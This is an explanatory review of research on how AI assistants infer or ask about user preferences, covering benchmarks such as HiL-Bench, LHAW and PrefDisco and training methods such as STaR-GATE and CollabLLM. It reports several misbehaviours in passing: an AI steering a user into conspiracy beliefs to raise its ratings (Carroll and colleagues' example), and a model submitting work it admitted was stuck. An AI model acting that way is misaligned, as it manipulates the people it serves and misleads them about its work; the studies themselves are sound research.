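Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On all three divisive pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. On one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. People were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, which the researchers estimated from all of each person's choices. Some participants may have been indifferent. The changing order may have swayed others, but the study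 didn't measure that separately.

Indifference makes the problem less serious for an assistant booking a flight. If the traveller values two flights almost equally, even a perfectly accurate answer helps little, so the assistant can just pick one. People are least consistent about choices where a mistake matters least to them. But when the choice is who gets a kidney, the patients are not indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out.

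The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session. Models of the same person in different sessions made the same prediction 80 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise. Even models fitted to simulated answers from a perfectly consistent rule made the same prediction only 89 per cent of the time.

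A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), studied 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person also agreed less as the time between sessions grew, so some of the change was probably drift. Some participants came to rely on fewer characteristics, while others varied without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but they note that the two can't be distinguished from choices alone.

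### Asking better questions

One approach is to ask questions that help people work out their preferences as they answer. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, questions the user and chooses each question based on the answers so far. The researchers tried three versions, in which the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the user to judge.

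They tested GATE with 388 people on three tasks:

- predicting which of 16 articles a person would want to read;
- predicting in which of 28 situations they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread;
- predicting which of 54 strings they would accept as a well-formed email address.

Each person spent up to five minutes answering questions, writing a description of their preferences or, in the articles task only, rating existing articles. They then judged the test cases. The model estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case, and it scored higher the sooner it gave their real answers a high probability.

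In these preregistered experiments, open questions did significantly better than the existing methods on articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions on stealing bread. The email result is less impressive because written descriptions made those predictions slightly worse than no information, and only asking about borderline cases did significantly better than no information. Part of GATE's advantage was speed. At the end of the five minutes it was still generally ahead, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

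Users found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. They also said it raised considerations they hadn't thought of, especially in the tasks about email addresses and stealing bread, where the difficult cases are less obvious.

People's written descriptions of their preferences left out more than they realized. People who described their taste in articles rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. Among people who described their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The person had based the rule on the addresses they could think of at the time, and asking about a borderline case could have shown them what it left out.

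The test can't show whether GATE found settled preferences, because it compares the model's predictions with judgments that people made a few minutes later, when they could still look back at their answers. A person who had just formed a preference might apply it consistently that afternoon and answer differently the following week.

### Informing people before asking

A better question doesn't help a user who lacks the knowledge to answer it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a new hiker buying boots. The hiker can name a size and a budget, but may not know that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. Asking about tread depth is useful only after the assistant has explained why it matters.

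Their model of users, CoPref, borrows three categories from economics:

- For a search feature, such as price, the user already has a preference, so a question is enough.
- For an experience feature, such as a neckline, the user may need to see examples.
- For a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, the user needs an explanation.

The same feature can belong to different categories for different people. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and let them either answer immediately or first request examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten immediately. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. But the researchers counted any written preference, so the study doesn't show whether these preferences would last or lead to a better purchase.

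Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test, CoShop, with simulated users based on 300 real people's records of clothes, films and books. The right answer is the last item the real person bought or rated at least 4 out of 5, and the simulated user's preferences are the features of that item. At first, the user is aware of only a few of these preferences. The assistant has up to five turns to ask questions, show items and explain features. The user becomes aware of another preference only if the assistant brings it up in a suitable way. The assistant then recommends five items, and the user picks one using only the preferences they are aware of by then, so they may not pick the right item even if it is on the list.

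The table shows how often the user ended up with the right item.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The stronger models had more trouble learning users' preferences than searching for a matching item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 per cent of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 28 per cent of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 per cent when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 28 per cent when some preferences required examples or explanations.

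No model volunteered explanations of technical features, although the instructions summarized the three categories. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The researchers also tested two models with the user's past ratings, and both scored lower on all three kinds of product than they did without them.

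The definition of the right answer limits what CoShop can show. Each simulated user has a complete set of preferences from the start and only has to become aware of them. A good explanation and a slanted one would reveal the same preference, so the test can't detect an assistant that talks people into things. A real shopper might also have been just as happy with another of the 37,570 items in the clothing catalogue. The researchers categorized features with a formula based on past purchases. This made a book's author a credence feature for every user, although most readers can name an author they like without an explanation.

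*AcCoRD* (2026) varies users' preferences in other ways. Some of its simulated shoppers have preferences about niche options they probably wouldn't think of on their own. Others want something the shop doesn't sell, and once the assistant has failed to find it, they accept an alternative.

The value-of-information rule still works if "right" means what the user would choose once they understood the options. Suppose an assistant is 70 per cent sure which of two pairs of boots is right, and the right pair is worth 10. If the user's uninformed answer is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing, because the assistant's own guess is better. If a short explanation raises this to 90 per cent, the answer is worth 2. The assistant should explain and ask as long as the user values the time and effort of reading and answering at less than 2.

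### People who learn by trying

Sometimes people have to try something to find out whether they like it, even after it has been explained to them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adapts a standard model of learning by trial and error. In a multi-armed bandit, a player chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to balance trying new machines against playing the one that has paid best so far.

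In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on how earlier ones turned out.
2. The assistant sees the request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person finds out how good the option was. The assistant doesn't, and can only infer it from later requests.

If the person already knows what they like and only makes occasional slips, the assistant can choose whatever they request most often. The same rule can fail badly if the person is still learning. Suppose a traveller knows that their flights go well 60 per cent of the time, but doesn't know that night trains would go well 80 per cent of the time. The traveller tries one night train, the trip happens to go badly, and they return to flying for good. An assistant that follows the most common request will keep booking flights, and the traveller will have, on average, one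 fewer good trip in every five.

Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can avoid this trap if the person most often requests the option that has worked best for them so far. The assistant keeps retrying every option, though less and less often, and otherwise follows the most common request. In time, the person learns the true value of each option and the requests settle on the best one.

They also trained assistants to help simulated people through 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. One simulated person usually requested the option with the best record so far and sometimes picked at random. An assistant that correctly modelled how this person learned raised the total reward by 2.1, while one that assumed the person already knew what they liked lowered it by 4.0.

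Another simulated person repeated an option after a success and switched at random after a failure. This is a poor way to learn alone, but the assistant can infer from it how the last round went. With help, this person fell only 3.5 points short of always having the best option, compared with 3.2 points for the best learner without help. Someone who reacts openly to each result can be easier to help than someone who learns well but reveals less.

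None of the experiments involved real people, and Chan and colleagues found that an assistant with the wrong model of how someone learns can do more harm than good. The traveller also has to sit through any bad journey the assistant arranges as an experiment. The assistant could instead suggest a night train and explain why, so the traveller can decide whether it is worth trying.

### When the assistant changes the preference

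In the bandit model, each option has a fixed value that the person gradually discovers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, θ can change at every step, and the next situation and the next θ both depend on the current situation, the current θ and what the assistant does.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first showing and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing +100. His ratings add up to more than zero by the third showing, so an AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time does best by converting him. A travel assistant with the same goal might persuade a traveller that layovers are pleasant, because people who don't mind layovers are easier to please.

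Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI whose user can change, and find a problem with each:

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user's preferences at the end | Rewards any influence that the user ends up approving of |
| The user's preferences at the start | Can prevent the user from changing their mind |
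| The preferences the user would have had without the AI | Can't help the user improve on them, and may still influence the user |
| Preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | May leave the AI little to do |
| Only the user's immediate preferences | Still rewards some influence, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice, and the AI may still influence the user |
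| Every set of preferences the user could come to have, by doing at least as well as inaction | May allow only inaction |

Asking the user doesn't always resolve the conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She has given two conflicting answers, and the assistant still has to decide which to follow. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour exists, but they note that people usually help each other acceptably without one.

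An assistant can shape a user's preferences by asking or by inferring, but in a single choice, asking is more likely to do so. The user gets the question while still forming a preference, and the casino bets show that the form of a question can reverse the answer. Inferring from old records may give the wrong result, but it doesn't change what the user wants before the assistant acts.

Over many choices, inferring is probably more likely than asking to shape the user's preference. The assistant's guess determines what the user experiences, the user gets used to it, and the records then appear to confirm the guess. A question at least reminds the user that there is an alternative. The evidence for this is weaker, because Carroll and colleagues' examples are theoretical. Li and colleagues checked whether GATE's questions had shifted people's judgments and saw no sign of it, but they compared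 different groups of about 20 to 30 people per method, so they could have missed a small shift.

An assistant can reduce both risks. Before an expensive booking, it can describe the two flights without revealing its guess, then ask which one the traveller wants and how much extra a direct flight is worth to them. If the traveller picks the direct flight at £90 extra but says it is worth only £60 extra, the assistant has learned that the preference isn't settled. It can then point out the conflict or hold a refundable fare while the traveller thinks. When it relies on inference for routine bookings, it can occasionally show an option that it would have ruled out based on its records.

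## Whether language models ask when they should

Asking well takes four abilities: noticing that something is missing, judging whether it matters, choosing the question, and using the answer. A travel assistant can fail at any of them. It may not notice that a request doesn't say whether layovers are acceptable, or it may notice and assume the traveller won't mind. It may ask something too vague to help, such as "Any other requirements?", or it may get a clear answer and still book the wrong flight. All four failures can lead to the same wrong booking, so a test that only counts correct bookings can't show which ability failed.

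### Noticing that something is missing

Researchers usually test whether language models ask when they should by hiding information that a task needs. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with tasks that agents could at least partly complete. A language model picked out details such as a threshold or a file's location and deleted one or two from each task. The researchers then ran agents on the shortened instructions and kept 285 variants. Agents always failed on 121 of these, had mixed results across attempts on 94, and reliably succeeded on 70. Gulati and colleagues later took the tasks for their timing experiments from this collection.

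Five models then tried the variants and could use a tool to question a simulated user. The table shows how often each model asked at least one question, as of February 2026.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

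Asking helped, but usually didn't fully make up for the missing details. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47 per cent of the variants when it couldn't ask and 78 per cent when it could. A task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. Opus had completed all of the original tasks, but that comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers had kept only tasks it had already completed at least once.

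A model that rarely asks may be able to infer much of what it needs. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79 per cent of the variants whether or not it could ask, so it could evidently fill many of the gaps itself. But GPT-5.2, which asked far more often, completed 69 per cent when it couldn't ask and 91 per cent when it could.

How often a model asks also depends on the test. When Gulati and colleagues ran three of these models on TheAgentCompany tasks from the same collection, all three asked far less often than the table shows, though the researchers used fewer of the tasks.

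Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, and that agents sometimes spotted the gap more easily when the detail was missing entirely. This is a concern in ordinary use because people often write vague requests.

Some gaps appear only once the work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents on such gaps with 300 tasks, half code repairs and half database queries. Human experts hid three to five gaps in each task. One request is for the number of "quick pit stops", without saying how quick they have to be. Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The agent can't guess the answers and has to resolve every gap to complete the task.

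Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11 per cent of the gaps in a database task when it could read only the task's description, but it asked about 61 per cent of them when it could also explore the database. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The table shows the results from April 2026. "Gaps found" is the share of gaps the model asked about, and "on target" is the share of its questions that were about a real gap.

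| Model | Database: gaps found | On target | Tasks solved | Code: gaps found | On target | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 39% | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 35% | 36% | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 17% | 27% | 52% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 5% | 24% | 57% | 2% |

When the same models had all the information from the start, they solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 per cent of the code tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models notice fewer gaps in code because they know common programming practice so well that they fill a gap with the usual solution.

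The success rates are low partly because an agent fails if it misses a single gap. Suppose an agent has a 61 per cent chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently. It will ask about all four in 14 per cent of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 36 per cent chance of doing so at least once, close to Opus's actual result of 39 per cent. With ten gaps, it would ask about them all in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, so an agent that notices most gaps can still be unreliable on a long job.

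### Judging whether it matters

A model doesn't always ask about a gap it notices. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly worked confidently from a false belief, and having someone to ask barely changed this. Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice a problem, but in 45 per cent of its failures in one category, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

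A model can also ask about details it doesn't need. On MCP-Atlas, agents reliably completed 20 of Pu and colleagues' 100 variants without the missing detail. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of all attempts, so it must have asked in at least 85 per cent of its attempts on those 20, even if it asked every time on the other 80.

Models can adjust how much they ask when told how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues added a sentence or two about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and ran it 300 times on MCP-Atlas with each version. The last column shows how much higher its average score for partial progress was than when it could not ask.

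| What the instructions said about the user | Questions asked | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions produced about two-thirds of the possible benefit. The next 62 added 6.6 points, and the last 80 added only 2.3. A sentence in the instructions can thus act as a crude penalty for asking questions, though the developer still has to know whether the user is busy.

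Judging what matters is harder when the missing information is about taste. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PrefDisco* by adding hidden preferences to ten ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They created 100 fictional people and paired each problem with ten of them. For each pair, a language model chose which of 20 to 25 possible preferences, such as a wish for reassurance or for technical terms, were relevant and how much weight each should have. Each problem had the same correct answer for everyone, but the fictional people wanted it explained differently.

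Each model explained its answers under three conditions. It knew nothing about the person, could ask a simulated user up to five questions, or received the full preference profile. Another language model rated how well each explanation suited the person. The researchers then calculated

100 × (rating after asking − rating of the generic answer) / (rating with the full profile − rating of the generic answer).

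A score of 0 means asking didn't help, and 100 means it helped as much as having the full profile. A negative score means the generic answer suited people better.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Of the 210 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 61 had negative scores. The paper's headline figure, that 29 per cent of attempts to personalize did worse than a generic answer, comes from this count. Each score is an average over many conversations, so the figure doesn't mean that 29 per cent of conversations went badly. The highest score was only 40, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, had no negative scores.

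The test's labels for which preferences were relevant are questionable. Three people checked 20 of the pairings, each with ten preferences the language model had labelled relevant and ten it had labelled irrelevant. The labels matched the majority view 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Some low scores may therefore reflect disagreement about which preferences were relevant.

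### Choosing the question

HiL-Bench penalizes both missed gaps and needless questions with a score called Ask-F1. If R is the share of gaps the agent asks about and P is the share of its questions that are on target, the score is

2 · P · R / (P + R).

An agent that finds 80 per cent of the gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5 per cent if 8 per cent of those questions are on target. In April 2026, the best score was 57.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. The same model scored 29.9 per cent on code, where about three-quarters of its questions were off target. Gemini 3.1 Pro found nearly as many gaps as Claude in the database tasks, but its questions were broader and less accurate.

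Ask-F1 weighs the two kinds of mistake by a fixed formula. The formula doesn't account for how busy the user is or how much harm a wrong guess would do, so the agent with the highest score isn't necessarily the one a particular user would want.

Pu and colleagues used a language model to check the questions for faults. Among attempts in which a model asked something, the share with a badly formed question ranged from 45 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 97 per cent for GPT-5.2. Usually the model had combined several questions into one. Users may not mind, since one message with three questions interrupts them once instead of three times. Asking about the wrong thing was a more serious fault and occurred in 35 to 47 per cent of these attempts.

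QuestBench, a 2025 test, focuses on how well models choose what to ask. According to Pu and colleagues, each of its reasoning problems is missing exactly one fact, and the model has to ask for it.

In PrefDisco, models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, though they were allowed five. Asking more was correlated with better results overall (0.45). But when models had to ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved results in social reasoning and worsened them in mathematics and science. So the models' problem wasn't simply that they asked too few questions.

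### Using the answer

A model can ask the right question and still misinterpret the reply or fail to use it. Pu and colleagues used a language model to check for faults in their tests. It found that models misinterpreted the user's reply in 8 to 30 per cent of the attempts that included a question, and failed to work the new information into the task in 7 to 15 per cent.

PrefDisco shows that giving a model someone's preferences can also make it worse at the task. Models solved 65.2 per cent of the problems with no information about the person, 61.8 per cent with the full profile, and 60.1 per cent when they had to ask. So two-thirds of the loss occurred without any conversation. The largest fall was 12.1 points, in competition mathematics, while accuracy on one set of common-sense questions rose by 5.4 points. Li and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics problems teaches models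 a few reliable ways to solve them. A model may then do worse if it has to avoid calculus because the user is a beginner.

An agent that is worse at asking questions can also make up for it by using the answers better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the test developers' leaderboard, compares GLM-5.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In spring 2026, both solved about 20 per cent of the tasks, although Gemini had an Ask-F1 of 43 per cent and GLM had 30. GLM resolved fewer gaps but was better at turning the answers into finished work.

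### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models do much better. The ranking gave these scores on 5 December 2026, with margins of error of about four to six points:

| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 9.7 | GPT-6 Astra: 65.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 38.3 | Claude Fable 5.2: 77.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.3 | Gemini 4 Argon: 62.0 |

Meta's Muse Wonder was first with 79.7. The ranking doesn't label the score, but the numbers fit the percentage of the 300 tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. The score isn't Ask-F1, so it doesn't show whether the newer models also ask fewer needless questions.

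The test or the way of running it may have changed since April, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in the ranking but averages 24 across the two halves of the test in the paper. Developers could also have trained their models on the 200 public tasks. Neither is likely to explain all of the rise from 10 to 65, but the scores may overstate how much the models have improved at asking in general.

Models are still worse at asking than at coding. In October 2026, Scale Labs reported that Gemini 4 Argon solved 99.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the instructions aren't deliberately incomplete. Its score on HiL-Bench, where they are, is 37 points lower. The comparison is rough, because half of HiL-Bench consists of database queries and the reasoning settings differed.

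General ability is also a poor guide to how well a model asks. Claude Opus 5.5 led Scale Labs' test of paid remote work in October but ranked sixteenth on HiL-Bench in December, with a score of 59.0. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored lower than its predecessor, though those differences are small enough to be partly due to chance.

### Why models may ask too little

One proposed cause is the way developers collect ratings. In preference training, a rater often compares single replies to a request. Suppose one reply to the London request proposes the cheap flight and another asks about layovers. In the earlier flight example, asking was worth more on average than guessing (9 versus 7), even after subtracting the user's trouble in answering. But the rater doesn't see the booking that the question leads to, so the rater prefers the proposal, and training makes the model more likely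 to guess next time.

Laidlaw and colleagues give this explanation but cite earlier work for it and don't test it themselves. Trinh and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents. Benchmarks usually reward finished work, so an agent that makes a lucky guess scores as well as one that asks a careful question. Training that rewards completed tasks also doesn't penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

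Some evidence fits this explanation. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who experienced the whole exchange were slightly more satisfied with an assistant that asked questions first. If raters prefer replies without questions, it may be because they don't see what the questions lead to. Claude Opus 4.6 also tended to submit work after detecting that it was stuck, as one would expect if it had learned that any answer is better than none.

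But GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 per cent of attempts on MCP-Atlas, which is hard to explain if ratings of single replies strongly discourage questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked more than twice as many questions when the user was waiting as when the user was busy. If training does discourage questions, a short instruction can largely undo the effect. The explanation also does little to account for models that don't detect the gap, which seems to have been the GPT models' main problem on HiL-Bench. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ratings of single replies and the other on ratings of whole conversations.

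### What developers want and what agents do

Developers also give their models written guidance. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" among the Model Spec's five main values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should infer what people intend and prefer from conversations, memories and other context.

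In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) also wanted the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a related guideline that models should state their assumptions as well as ask questions when appropriate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

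"As appropriate" leaves the difficult judgment to the model. Written guidance also describes what a developer wants its models to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the new document.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its usage data suggest that the training has had some effect. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

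Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). The agent might have avoided some of these by asking first. Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 per cent because the user had changed the requirements, which an earlier question might not have prevented.

Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and product features, such as a mode in which it plans before acting, may affect how often it asks. The data show when Claude asks, but not whether the answers were worth interrupting the user.

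Figures on how often agents stop can also mix questions about preferences with requests for permission. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that, in one mode of its coding tool, about 7 per cent of chats include at least one interruption to the user. These interruptions occur when a safety check blocks an action, so they are weak evidence of whether the agent knows what the user wants.

### How far to trust simulated users

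All the tests of the four abilities use simulated users. Such tests can show that a model failed to notice missing information, because the researchers know what they removed. They are much less useful for deciding how often a model should ask, because a simulated user answers at once, is never busy and doesn't get annoyed.

The simulated user in HiL-Bench is especially rigid. A language model compares each question with a list of the hidden gaps. If the question matches one, the agent gets the stored answer; otherwise, it is told "irrelevant question". This makes the test easy to repeat, but a sensible question that the designers didn't think of counts as needless. Pu and colleagues' simulated user also answers only questions about the deleted details, and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else.

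The simulated users in PrefDisco answer truthfully but volunteer nothing. Real people often mention preferences they weren't asked about, which would make the assistant's job easier, but they also misunderstand questions and contradict themselves, which would make it harder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations may not capture the full complexity of how people express preferences.

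A few studies have checked whether results with simulated users also hold for real people. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant did better than one trained by imitation, both with simulated players and with real ones. The real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' small check of REVOIR, people usually agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory, but were more lenient.

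The size of an advantage may not carry over as well from simulated users to real people. With simulated users, Hyk and Saisubramanian's CLIPR was 22 points more accurate than GATE on kitchen tasks. In their study with 30 people, it led by about 5 points across all 55 decisions. The two tests used different decisions, so the simulated users may not account for the whole difference.

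## Training language models to ask

If rating single replies teaches a model to guess, a developer can instead rate how the conversation turns out after the model asks a question. The developer starts with a complete account of what someone wants and hides part of it from the model. A second language model plays the user and can read the full account. The model being trained asks this simulated user questions and then does the task. Training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the conversations that ended well. In the London example, the hidden part might be that the traveller won't accept a layover. Asking about layovers lets the model book the right flight every time, instead of sometimes guessing wrong.

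The developer knows what is missing from each request, so nobody has to rate the model's questions. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a good outcome, and they have made different choices.

### Early versions of the method

In *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 received everyday tasks, such as recommending a book, along with the profile of a fictional person, and wrote an ideal reply for that person. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, was given only the task and could ask a simulated user up to three questions. The researchers generated ten conversations for each task and person, then trained Mistral on the one after which the original Mistral model gave the ideal reply the highest probability.

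After two rounds of this, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks. Much of the gain seems to have come from the model using the answers better. The original model's win rate reached at most 57 per cent when it wrote its replies from the trained model's conversations instead of its own. Training on the questions alone made the results worse, because the model lost its ability to reply and just kept asking questions. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training the model on its own replies.

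In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) used factual questions that can have several correct answers, and simulated one user for each answer. They scored a clarifying question by the share of these users who got the answer they expected after replying to it, and a direct answer by the share who expected that answer. For example, if a question about football could mean either of two sports, a direct answer satisfies one of the two users, while asking which sport they mean could satisfy both. When asking and answering scored the same, they preferred the direct answer.

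They compared this reward with scores from a model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The table shows how well the final answers matched the expected ones, from 0 to 100, when the models always asked a question.

| Base model | Before reward training | Rewarded for single replies | Rewarded for the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
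| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Preferences between single replies poorly predicted which questions were useful. This supports part of the explanation for why models ask too few questions, but it doesn't show that such preferences make models ask less often.

The simulated users also knew the answers they were supposed to be looking for. Zhang and colleagues rejected replies that contained the answer, but asking still raised Llama 2's score from 25 to 38 on questions with one correct answer. Some replies may therefore have contained hints that a real user couldn't give. When the Llama 2 version could choose whether to ask, its decisions about when to answer directly were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for random decisions that led to clarifying questions equally often.

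Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer conversations about writing, coding and mathematics. To score one reply, they let the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, and averaged the results over several possible continuations. Each conversation's score was

task success − min(λ · length, 1) + engagement,

where λ sets the penalty for length and engagement is a rating from 0 to 1 by another language model. In one coding example, the model could either ask about the user's requirements or write a program that turned out to be wrong. Measured by immediate task success, both scored zero. Looking two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct program.

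The researchers then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants: the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained one. Users of the trained assistant were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than users of the original and took 10.4 per cent less time. They also took 15.6 per cent less time than users of the assistant that was only instructed to ask, which often asked unnecessary questions. But some participants complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

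### Learning to recover hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues reward a model for how much of the missing information it recovers. They began with long descriptions that people had written of photographs, and processed each one as follows:

1. A language model splits the description into separate details and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?"
2. The researchers hide between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a language model rewrites the rest as a short request.
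3. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who knows the full description. It then writes its own description for an image generator.
4. A judge, also a language model, checks which of the hidden details the assistant's description contains.

If H is the set of hidden details, w_i is the importance of detail i, and χ_i is 1 if the final description passes the check for that detail and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

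Σ w_i · χ_i / Σ w_i, with both sums over H.

In training, all the details had the same weight. One request for a picture of a caution sign contained 14 details and left out eight, including the horse and buggy on the sign. If the assistant's description included six of the eight, the reward would be 0.75.

The assistant had 32 conversations about each request. Training made its behaviour in a conversation more likely if the reward was above the average for that request, and less likely if it was below. Suppose the request doesn't mention a blue sky, but the assistant always guesses that there is one. The guess raises the reward equally in all 32 conversations, so training doesn't reinforce it. Training mainly reinforces questions that recover more missing details than the assistant's usual questions do.

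The researchers trained one version of the assistant with patient users and another with impatient ones. A patient user answers one question for every hidden detail. An impatient user may stop earlier, and the probability of stopping after b answers or fewer is (b/B)^1.5, where B is the number of questions available. With eight questions available, the user has a 35 per cent chance of stopping after four or fewer. The assistant doesn't know when the user will stop, so the researchers expected it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first.

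The table shows the average share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests. Two of the original model's figures come from subtracting the reported gains from the trained models' scores.

| Test | Original model | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
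| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Assistant decides when to stop, impatient user | 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

With a patient user, training raised the share from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. Without questions, the model trained with patient users did no better than the original, so its improvement came from asking better rather than guessing better. The model trained with impatient users made a small but statistically significant gain of 3 points without questions. Training with impatient users gave no advantage, even when the test users were impatient too.

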